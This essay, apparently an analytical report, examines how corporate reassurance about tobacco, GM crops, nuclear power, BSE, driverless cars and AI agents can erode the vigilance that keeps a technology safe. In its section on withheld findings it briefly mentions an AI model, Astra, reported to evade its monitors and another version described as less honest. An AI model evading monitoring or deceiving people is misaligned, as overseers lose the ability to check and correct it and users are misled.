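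The tobacco companies told smokers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and said they believed their products were not harmful to health. They said their responsibility for people's health came before every other consideration in their business. They also promised to pay for research and cooperate with public health authorities.

At least one of the signatories had reason to doubt the statement. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. This does not prove that every executive who signed the statement in January 1954 disbelieved it, but the industry kept denying the link as the evidence grew much stronger. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists visited American laboratories and reported that almost everyone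 they met accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades.

Cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then recovered and kept rising until 1963, the year before the US Surgeon General officially concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The Frank Statement was only one of several possible causes of the recovery. The companies also advertised constantly and introduced filter cigarettes, which many smokers thought were safer. And smokers had a strong reason to welcome the message, because they enjoyed smoking and found it hard to quit.

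Nobody measured the effect of the statement on its own, so "it bought ten years" is a judgement about the industry's whole strategy. The industry only had to persuade people that it was an open question whether cigarettes were safe. A promise of more research suited this aim because it sounded responsible and postponed the answer.

The Frank Statement looked more candid than the Nevada advertisements because it mentioned the alarming experiments in its opening lines and promised an advisory board of scientists from outside the industry. A newspaper reader in 1954 could not have told it apart from an honest company's response to early and uncertain evidence.

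### Monsanto's advertisements for modified food

In the summer of 1998, the American company Monsanto spent about £1 million on British newspaper advertisements promoting genetically modified (GM) crops, and ran a similar campaign in France. It presented the crops as thoroughly tested and good for the environment, and printed contact details for opponents such as Greenpeace, inviting readers to hear the other side.

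The campaign came at a bad time. Two years earlier, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. The Prince of Wales attacked GM food in a national newspaper as the campaign began, and in August a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats.

That autumn Monsanto's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, described a continuing collapse in British support for GM food in a confidential memo, which Greenpeace obtained and published in November. Monsanto therefore knew before outsiders did that the campaign was not working. In 1999 the company's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that Monsanto had irritated and antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

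Shapiro's verdict is striking because it went against his own interest, but neither it nor the polling isolates the effect of the advertisements from everything else that happened that summer. Support was already falling before the advertisements appeared. They may have made matters worse by drawing attention to a subject many shoppers had never considered, or they may have been too weak to stop the decline.

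The central safety claim has held up. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But in 1999 Britain's advertising regulator upheld several complaints that some of the supporting claims were misleading. Monsanto was also asking shoppers to accept a change that mostly benefited farmers and the company, so even those who fully believed the safety claims had little reason to want the product.

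### Nuclear advertising that may have worked

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American nuclear industry paid for a national advertising campaign, and Ann Bisconti ran the research on it from 1983. In *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective*, Bisconti (2021) maintains that the campaign changed people's minds. She was judging a campaign she had helped to run, but she also describes a failure. An early television commercial used the song "Tomorrow" from the musical *Annie* to explain that America would need nuclear power and coal until solar energy was ready. Viewers remembered the solar energy but missed the nuclear part.

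From then on her team tested every advertisement before using it and rejected more than half. To measure whole campaigns, the researchers asked a panel about nuclear energy before and after a period of advertising. Panel members then opened a sealed envelope with pictures of the advertisements and said which they remembered. Bisconti subtracted the change in attitude among people who remembered none from the change among those who remembered some.

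net effect = change among people who recalled the advertisements − change among people who did not

For instance, if support rose by seven points among those who remembered the advertisements and by three points among the rest, she would credit the advertising with four points. For 1992, she calculated that a $6.2 million budget had made about 8.1 million Americans, roughly 4% of adults, more favourable to nuclear energy, at a cost of 76 cents per person.

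This is a better method than asking viewers whether an advertisement changed their minds, as the Nevada pollsters did, and it removes any trend that affects everybody equally. But nobody assigned people at random to see the advertisements. People who are becoming interested in nuclear power will notice more advertisements about it, and may also be warming to it for other reasons. The subtraction would then count a change that was already under way as an effect of the advertising. Random assignment, for example by running the campaign only in randomly chosen cities, would have dealt with this problem.

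Even so, a modest success for the national campaign is plausible, because it aimed only to improve readers' opinion of nuclear power, while the Nevada campaign aimed to persuade people to live near the waste. Both campaigns ran in 1991 and 1992 on behalf of the same industry, so the public's dread of nuclear technology cannot fully explain what happened in Nevada.

### Airlines stop advertising safety

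Airlines instead mostly avoided the subject. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, cites the historian Richard Popp's finding that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Any of these might have made a passenger think of a crash.

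Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, and assured travellers that it was safe and secure. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. In 1992 an American jury found that the airline's security failures amounted to wilful misconduct. The aviation security expert Glen Winn told Fortune that Lockerbie finally persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

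Flying became far safer over the same decades, and people flew much more. Airlines' silence about safety in their advertisements doesn't deserve credit for either change. Fares fell, aircraft became more reliable, governments set rules, and public investigators published the causes of crashes, so travellers could learn about the danger without advertisements. Gioino offers no polling on whether avoiding the word "safe" made passengers calmer, and an airline that advertised its safety record in 1995 might have done well.

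Airlines hid mountains and mechanics from their customers in the 1930s, when flying was dangerous, and avoided the subject of danger again in the 1990s, when it was not. Advertising that looks the same in both cases is not candid, and it is no more evidence about the risk than a mascot is.

### What a handful of famous campaigns can show

True messages did not reliably calm people better than false ones. Cigarette sales rose for years after the tobacco companies' false statement, while support collapsed as Monsanto made its largely accurate safety claim. What people stood to gain or lose seems to have mattered more. Smokers wanted to keep smoking, and magazine readers gave up nothing by viewing nuclear power more favorably. In Nevada and Britain, the sponsors asked people to accept a hazard they had not chosen, while most of the benefits went to others. People in Nevada also had a long-standing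 quarrel with the agency in charge.

The tobacco companies told the public things that contradicted what they privately knew, and in Nevada the sponsors' private purpose contradicted their stated one. Outsiders discovered both deceptions only through documents that the sponsors had meant to keep secret. Tone did not reveal the deception, since the most deceptive of these messages also sounded the most concerned about its readers' health.

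These patterns come from a few famous campaigns in four industries, and campaigns usually become famous because something went wrong. Suppose that companies run 100 calming campaigns, of which 80 work and 20 fail. If historians hear about 5% of the successes and 60% of the failures, they will know of 4 successes and 12 failures, and will conclude that three in four campaigns fail when only one in five does. Leaks add to this bias, because an executive is more likely to leak a plan that looks manipulative than a dull one, such as a memo that recommends publishing the data. The newsletter that printed the Nevada plan also described a consultant's advice that North Carolina's waste authority scatter the opposition by announcing 12 or 13 possible sites when only 5 to 7 were real.

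Sponsors are biased the other way, towards publicising their successes, so Bisconti's account does not correct the imbalance. There are also too few cases to separate the causes. Nevada combined an unwanted hazard, a distrusted agency and an exposed plan, and there is no otherwise similar case in which the plan stayed secret.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Hearing from a company what the experts think does not always calm people, as Nevada showed. False reassurance does not always fail quickly either, since Americans were smoking more per person in 1963 than when the Frank Statement appeared.

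## How reassurance can make a technology less safe

People who believed the Frank Statement may have smoked more, but each cigarette was as poisonous as before. How dangerous a reactor or an AI agent is, by contrast, depends partly on how carefully people guard it. Engineers install spare pumps, inspectors look for cracks, and users read an agent's emails before it sends them. If a calming message makes these people less careful, the technology becomes more dangerous even without any change to the machine itself.

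### The argument and its weak points

The argument has three premises.

1. Calming messages lower people's concern about a hazard.
2. Concern is part of what makes regulators, users and a company's own staff protect against it.
3. Companies send calming messages whether or not the hazard has shrunk.

If all three are true, protection falls while the hazard stays where it was, and the expected harm goes up.

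Even a small loss of protection can matter. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year in an office, and the people who check its work catch 95 of them.

harm = number of mistakes × share that nobody catches

Suppose checkers catch 95 of every 100 mistakes, so five get through. If they relax a little and catch 90, ten get through. The harm has doubled, yet anyone who looked at the checkers' record would still think they were doing well.

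Calming messages often fail to lower the general public's concern. The Nevada Initiative won over hardly anyone, and Pew's measure of concern about AI hasn't fallen since 2023, despite companies' spending on advertising. A campaign that irritates people could even add to the pressure for regulation. But the general public makes few of the decisions that keep people safe. A few managers decide whether a power station gets a flood wall, and a few inspectors decide how closely to look at a carcass. They hear reassuring messages at work all year, and many of them have reasons to want those messages to be true.

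Concern protects people, but so do laws, lawsuits and insurance, and a spare pump installed last year still works when everybody is calm. So the second premise matters most for protections that need continued effort, such as inspections and drills, and for those that haven't been built yet.

One objection to the claim that reassurance can make a technology less safe is that fear can lead to the wrong precautions. After September 2001, for example, some travellers drove to avoid flying, even though driving is more dangerous. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, described another case in *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). In 2002 the public learned that TEPCO had covered up faults at its plants. To win back trust, the company wrote thick manuals and began to record and announce every fault, following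 the same procedure for trivial faults as for serious ones. It also brought in managers from other departments to make the nuclear division less secretive. TEPCO later concluded that the paperwork had taken up staff time without preventing a major accident, and that the reshuffle may have weakened the groups responsible for reactor safety. Reassuring the public about the trivial faults might have made the plants safer, so whether concern improves safety depends on what people are worried about.

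The third premise doesn't apply to every company. A developer that calls its agent safer only after making it safer, and can show this, lowers concern for a good reason, and its customers can drop precautions they no longer need. The argument is about messages the company would have put out whether or not the agent was safer, such as a mascot or a slogan. It still applies if the executive behind the message sincerely believes it but would have believed it whatever the tests found.

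Finally, accidents often bring the concern back, as the regulators' response to Three Mile Island showed, so someone might accept all three premises and still argue that the problem corrects itself. But this correction comes only after an accident has done damage, and it works badly for harms that take years to appear.

### Japan's myth of safety

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi and disabled nearly all of its safety equipment. Three reactors melted down. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, and many still could not go home when the agency completed its report in 2015.

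The Japanese nuclear industry had worked hard to seem harmless. In the early 1990s, a state-owned nuclear corporation created Pluto-kun, a rosy-cheeked cartoon character, to promote plutonium as a fuel. In a promotional film, Pluto-kun explained that swallowed plutonium mostly passes straight through the body, and the film showed a boy drinking some. This is roughly right, though plutonium dust in the lungs is far more dangerous. The corporation recalled the film after protests, including one from the American energy secretary. There is no evidence that Pluto-kun made any reactor less safe, but he shows that a cute character can be used to make factual claims, which Jolly and the Dots so far have not been.

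TEPCO's own publicity was duller but probably mattered more. In 2001 the power companies set out to bring a million visitors to their nuclear plants, and TEPCO used employees from across the company as guides. Their script was based on the idea that nuclear power is dangerous and so has to be controlled. But company policy was not to volunteer specific risks, so visitors heard only that TEPCO had taken safety measures and the plants were, on the whole, safe. TEPCO concluded that this had gradually created "the myth of safety". After the accident, some guides said they regretted telling people that the plants were absolutely safe.

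After a company has assured the public that its technology is safe, later safety improvements can look like an admission that it wasn't. In a reform policy from October 2012, TEPCO (2012) listed its reasons for adding no new protection against severe accidents since 2002. One was that new measures might make people near the plants think there was something wrong with the existing ones. TEPCO also feared that such measures would give momentum to the anti-nuclear movement, help people who were suing, and lead to demands that the reactors stay shut until the work was finished. The industry's federation had opposed making severe-accident measures compulsory, partly because of a lawsuit over the licence of another company's plant.

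The same reasoning affected protection against tsunamis. TEPCO originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a wave of 3.1 metres and raised that to 5.7 metres in 2002. A government panel thought a very large earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, and in 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that one could cause a wave of up to 15.7 metres. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen. Managers doubted the calculation, and in June 2009 they asked a civil engineering society to review it. An employee who worried about the delay got a working group started in August 2010, seven months before the tsunami.

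According to TEPCO, the people in charge of the plant's equipment design assumed that even acknowledging the need for tsunami protection would mean admitting the plant was unsafe. They expected residents and regulators to accept only perfect protection. TEPCO feared this demand for zero risk, which it had helped teach the public to make. As a result, the company overlooked cheaper steps, such as waterproofing the battery rooms and keeping spare power supplies ready, which it now thinks might have prevented the worst of the release.

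TEPCO's fear of contradicting its own message was one of several causes of the delay, and nobody can say how much of the delay it caused. TEPCO also says that its managers cared most about keeping the reactors running, that they thought a long loss of power was very unlikely, and that extra measures meant extra work. The company would have disliked paying for the wall even if it had never tried to reassure the public. Cost is a weaker explanation for the battery rooms, but there TEPCO also blames a lack of imagination, since its staff were thinking about how to keep the water out and not about what to do once it got in.

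TEPCO's account deserves some trust because it is damaging to the company. TEPCO wrote the 2013 document after critics had dismissed its previous report as self-justification. In it, the company admits both that it was afraid to alarm people and that it saved money, although an executive might still find the fear less shameful to admit.

Outside investigators confirmed the complacency but did not trace it to publicity. Yukiya Amano, who led the IAEA, wrote that people in Japan widely assumed an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable" (World Nuclear News, *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*). The operators accepted this assumption and the regulators did not challenge it (Dalton, 2015, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident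 Independent Investigation Commission, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in 2012. He pointed out that the bureaucracy that regulated nuclear power was also responsible for promoting it.

Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. The cultural explanation is hard to accept because American investigators had found much the same state of mind in Pennsylvania 33 years earlier.

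### Three Mile Island and the belief that plants were safe enough

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the equipment had been good enough and that the basic problems were with people and organisations. The word "mindset" came up constantly in the testimony, and a senior official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, said it five times in ten minutes.

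The accident began when a valve opened to relieve pressure and then stuck. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the machinery had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the reactor core uncovered and badly damaged. If they had left the cooling alone, the accident would have been minor.

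Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, interfering with the emergency cooling after a valve stuck. Their reactor was running at only 9% of its power, and nothing serious happened. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo warning that the same error at full power could damage the fuel and urging the company to give operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but the company did not send the instructions.

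The President's Commission attributed this failure to the industry's good record. After years in which reactors had apparently hurt no member of the public, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction", and people stopped asking whether the existing safeguards were adequate.

The record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. American nuclear plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years, the total of the years each reactor had operated. If the true rate of serious accidents had been one in every 133 reactor-years, the industry would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through 400 reactor-years without one.

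(1 − 1/133)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With the 72 reactors operating in 1979, that rate would mean a serious accident every 22 months. So a record with no serious accidents could not quite rule out a rate that nobody would have tolerated.

The official Reactor Safety Study of the mid-1970s had already shown that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that engineers had designed the plants to withstand, and could be just as serious. The commission calculated from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the first 400 reactor-years. The NRC had not used the study systematically when reviewing designs.

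All this is strong evidence that people who are convinced a technology is safe do a poor job of keeping it safe, but little evidence that publicity convinces them. The commission traced the conviction to years without visible harm. It came closest to blaming promotion when it criticized the NRC, which had split off from an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power and still had some of that agency's promotional attitude. TEPCO's documents offer a little more evidence about the role of publicity. The company's diagram of how it came to be unprepared includes a desire to believe that safety was adequate, next to the difficulty of explaining to outsiders that it was not. Its annual reviews of its own safety culture kept finding no sign of decline.

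The mindset was also hard to remove. Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* quotes a report in which the NRC admitted that the belief that accidents were impossible had not disappeared "in all quarters" even after Three Mile Island, and that the accident's lesson would fade.

### Mad cow disease and the people who enforced the rules

Sometimes reassurance leads people outside the organisation that gives it to relax. In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. From 1989 the government required slaughterhouses to remove the brain, the spinal cord and other tissues most likely to be infectious. It also repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of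 the cameras.

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught BSE. The official investigation, The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the announcement came.

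The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* has a harsher headline than the inquiry's words about lying would suggest, but the two are compatible. Officials believed beef was safe and said so, but they did not mention that people might be able to catch the disease, even though they knew this was possible. Shoppers could not tell from this whether the government had ruled out the danger or only thought it unlikely.

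More importantly for safety, the BSE Inquiry found that officials had not told the people who carried out and enforced the precautions about the possible risk to humans either. To slaughterhouse workers who think beef is safe anyway, a rule about spinal cords looks like bureaucracy, and they have little reason to slow down on a fast line to follow it. They would have a good reason if they knew the rule might be keeping a fatal brain disease out of the food supply. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as clean.

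The government's position, reasonable in theory, was that beef was safe, or safe enough, because slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts. But repeating that beef was safe without explaining why took away the reason for removing those parts. A developer would make the same mistake if it told customers that its agent is safe without adding that this depends on somebody reading the permission requests.

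Slaughterhouses would have broken some rules even if officials had been candid, and nobody can say how many infections better enforcement would have prevented. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than some scientists feared. The officials therefore had some reason to think the risk was small, but they were wrong to treat the question as settled. The Independent quotes the inquiry's remark that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", even though many of them could see the risk. According to The Health Foundation, the inquiry recommended that governments take reasonable precautions and be open about a risk even when it seems unlikely.

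Three Mile Island provides a second case, in which the wish to keep people calm is clearer. The President's Commission found that the NRC gave emergency planning a low priority. It found evidence that the agency did so because it was confident in the reactors' built-in safeguards and wanted to avoid raising public concern about nuclear power. People who tried to get local officials to make emergency plans found them apathetic. The commission partly blamed this on the attitude of the NRC and the plant's operator, which considered an accident affecting people more than about two miles away too unlikely to worry about.

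When the accident happened, no community within five miles had an emergency plan, and the county plans did not describe an evacuation in detail. The NRC was soon discussing evacuations as far out as 20 miles. Very little radiation escaped, so the lack of detailed plans caused only several days of confusion and fear, but it could have led to deaths in a worse accident.

### Findings that do not get out

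An organisation that wants to keep people calm may also withhold what it finds out, which leaves everyone else unable to protect themselves. In 2003 TEPCO decided that seven faults under the sea near its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant might be active. It told the regulator but not the residents, because it had concluded that the faults posed no problem. In 2007 one of them caused the earthquake that shook the plant. TEPCO responded by strengthening the role of a coordinator who was supposed to speak up for local people. The coordinator was present in June 2008 when managers discussed the 15.7-metre wave, but the company still did not announce it. TEPCO says the managers feared that news of an uncertain risk would make residents anxious and keep the reactors idle for longer.

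Self-censorship can begin before there is a finding to hide. The Independent reports that government advisory committees on BSE repeatedly softened their assessments of the risk to avoid causing alarm. A minister who read such an assessment would not know that the committee had softened it.

The closest parallel at an AI company concerns jobs. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in the previous months. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Four people familiar with the matter told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do.

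OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesman said that the team rigorously studies how AI affects the economy, including where it may cause disruption, and that the company had expanded this research since hiring its first chief economist. After Cunningham's message, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as raise problems.

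Cunningham gave up a good job, which makes the complaint more credible than an anonymous one. But Wired's other sources were anonymous, and its report did not present a finished study that OpenAI had refused to release. Kwon's reply also does not settle the main question. If researchers may publish a problem only together with a solution, the problems nobody can solve yet will be published last, even though governments most need time to prepare for those. It is unknown whether OpenAI applied such a rule, but it has published safety findings that were probably unwelcome, such as Astra's ability to evade its monitors.

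Slow news about jobs can leave people less protected, though it does not cause a meltdown. Their protection depends on unemployment insurance, retraining and students' choice of career, which all take years to change.

### What to look for at an AI company

These cases differ in who has to believe the calming message before it does any damage.

| How protection is lost | Who has to be persuaded | What would show it at an AI company | What would count against it |
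|---|---|---|---|
| The company is bound by its message | Nobody, if the company fears the cost of contradicting itself | Staff oppose a safeguard because it would imply that earlier versions were unsafe | The company fixes a product already on sale and says what was wrong |
| The company believes its message | Its own executives and staff | Their private risk estimates fall without better test results, and warnings about near misses go unanswered | Private estimates fall only when the evidence improves |
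| Those who operate the safeguards relax | Regulators, customers or users | They check less than similar people who did not get the message | They check just as often |
| The company holds back findings | Nobody | Unwelcome results appear later, or less often, than welcome ones | Both appear at about the same rate |

Reassurance has to persuade people outside the company only when the danger comes from relaxed safeguards, and even then it need not persuade the general public. Persuading the slaughterhouse workers and the county officials was enough. So a poll in which most people distrust AI companies doesn't show that the companies' reassurance is harmless. A company bound by its message may even behave worse when the public is hard to calm, because admitting a problem would then do it more harm. TEPCO, for example, held back when the public was anxious.

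A developer could easily collect some of this evidence from logs it already keeps. It could show a reassuring welcome message to a random half of an agent's new users, then count how often each half opens the details of an action before approving it. There is reason to expect a difference, because drivers have readily come to rely too much on cars that partly steer themselves.

Private estimates are harder to get. An outside evaluator could survey a company's engineers anonymously every few months about how likely they think a serious incident is, and compare their answers with test results from the same period. If their estimates were much higher than any in the company's advertising, the advertising would not have misled them, although the company might still be bound by its public claims or be withholding information.

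Proof that a company's public reassurances have constrained its decisions is usually in its internal files. TEPCO's became public 19 months after the Fukushima accident, and only because the company had to explain the disaster. At an AI developer, a lawsuit or a whistleblower could expose such proof sooner.

When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it openly called the new model less honest than the last one. The model was not yet on sale, so OpenAI had no earlier assurance to take back, and the decision doesn't show whether such assurances constrain the company. It would be harder for OpenAI to admit a serious fault in GPT-6 Astra, which it has told customers is the safe choice for running Dots.

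## Calming statements about AI checked against the record

Companies have tried to calm people about self-driving cars, chatbots' effects on mental health, AI's use of water and electricity, the security of encryption, and the models they have not yet released. Enough evidence has come out about each to ask what the company said, what evidence it offered, what it already knew, what came out later, and whether the message brought people's beliefs closer to the actual risk. Researchers rarely surveyed the audience before and after, so the answer to the last question usually depends on what someone who believed the message would have concluded.

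### Autopilot and the drivers who believed the name

Tesla announced Autopilot in 2014. The system can steer, brake and keep a car in its lane, but a driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over because it makes mistakes. Tesla later sold a more ambitious version as Full Self-Driving, which also needed a driver's supervision. These names matter for safety because a driver who takes them literally may see no need to watch the road.

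Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. It can develop without any advertising. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 3,000 miles. Someone who drives 30 miles a day will go 100 days, on average, before seeing one, and may have stopped paying attention by then.

A system's name can also mislead people about what is safe. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, asked about 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems. It gave them the systems' names but not the makers. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, and no more than a third thought so for any other system. Only Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other four, allowed hands-free driving.

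The institute later surveyed about 600 people who regularly used such systems. Among Autopilot users, 42% were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. But the figure for Super Cruise was 53%, so a modest name doesn't stop people from trusting a system too much if the car lets them take their hands off the wheel.

An experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety came closer to isolating the effect of the message, because everyone drove the same car. Researchers told some participants that the car's system was called AutonoDrive and stressed what it could do. They told the others that it was called DriveAssist and stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group more often thought the car had abilities it lacked. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

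Tesla knew that drivers had to pay attention, since it told them to in its manuals and dashboard warnings, but its marketing suggested otherwise. A 2016 promotional video opened with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the company had mapped the video's route in advance and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

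Tesla also published quarterly figures in which its cars using Autopilot went several times further between crashes than the average American car. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where all cars crash less often per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. The figures therefore can't show how much Autopilot itself improved safety.

In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Autopilot. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and it warned that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much.

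A 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, is an example of such trust. George McGee dropped a phone and reached for it while driving a Tesla on Autopilot. The car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside a parked car. McGee testified that he had believed the Tesla would brake for an obstacle. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

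The plaintiffs' lawyer had argued that the word "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control. It then asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). One verdict about one driver is weak evidence of how common overtrust is, and the surveys are a better guide.

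California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla's advertising, maintaining that the company's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still cannot, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. An administrative judge agreed that the marketing broke state law and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. In December 2025 the department accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. Tesla could keep making cars, and would lose its dealer licence for a month only if it failed to deal with the word "Autopilot" within 60 days, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*.

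California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The company had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. The correction came more than eleven years after Tesla introduced the Autopilot name, and people who had bought its cars in the meantime had learned that name.

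### Cruise and the injured pedestrian

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated driverless taxis. In July 2023 it took out a full-page ad in the New York Times and several local papers with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers." Dnistran (2023), in *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism*, reports that the text mentioned the more than 40,000 Americans who had died in crashes the year before, and that a former head of NHTSA criticised the ad.

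Cruise had no evidence that its cars would have prevented those road deaths, although the deaths were real and a computer doesn't drive drunk or text. Its fleet had driven fewer than five million miles without a human driver. Americans suffer about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would cover five million miles without a death about 94% of the time.

chance of no deaths = e^(−5 × 0.013) ≈ 0.94

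Cruise's figures on ordinary collisions were more informative, because collisions are much more common. Cruise was already in serious trouble in October 2023, when Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, relied on these figures to tell analysts that Cruise's cars had far fewer collisions than human drivers (Hull and Welch, 2023).

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, according to ETA's *Humans make terrible drivers*. A human driver might also have hit her, but the engineer Philip Koopman told Michigan Public (2023) that a human would find out where the pedestrian was before moving the car again.

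Cruise said it gave regulators the whole video immediately. California's DMV said it did not receive the part showing the car dragging a pedestrian until ten days later, after asking for it. Fortune (2023) reports that the department suspended Cruise's permits because the company had omitted key facts. Within weeks, Cruise grounded its fleet, recalled nearly 1,000 cars, and lost its chief executive, Kyle Vogt. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxis the following month.

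Michigan Public describes a report by the Intercept, based on internal documents, that Cruise knew its cars had difficulty detecting children. A car can have this weakness and still crash less often than a human on average, so the documents don't prove the collision figures wrong, but they show a risk that an average can leave out. Parents deciding whether to support robotaxis on their street would want to know about both the collision figures and the difficulty detecting children.

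The advertisement may have been roughly right about ordinary collisions. But it gave readers a less accurate view of the risk if they concluded that Cruise had shown its cars would save lives, or that the company would be honest about the cars' failures.

### Waymo's crash counts

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has run driverless taxis for longer than Cruise did and publishes much more about their crashes. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

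EVwire reports that over the 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo had 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45. That implies about 48 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. A count that small could easily have been one or eight by chance, so the true reduction is probably between 82% and 99%, if Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right.

That estimate is the weakest part of the comparison, because Waymo's researchers had to work out how often humans would crash on the same kinds of streets, including crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo publishes its data and methods and updates them in step with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check the count of Waymo's own crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared insurance claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles and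 found 92% fewer for Waymo than for human drivers.

The Verge Today sets out several objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group. One is that Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured. Waymo replies that an empty car can still hurt people outside it, and that empty cars alone are unlikely to explain such a large reduction. The group also questioned the airbag figures. Waymo answered that its airbags inflate even without passengers, and that it also counts airbags that inflate in the other vehicles.

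The campaigners also point out that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, and that Waymo had covered only 0.004% of that distance. The figure is now about 0.008%, but the reliability of a safety comparison depends on the number of crashes rather than the share of miles, just as a poll of 1,000 people can be accurate in a country of 300 million. There are plenty of injuries to compare but too few deaths, since average human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over 270 million miles. The data also come from only five cities, most of them warm and dry, so they provide little evidence of how the cars would cope with a winter in Minneapolis.

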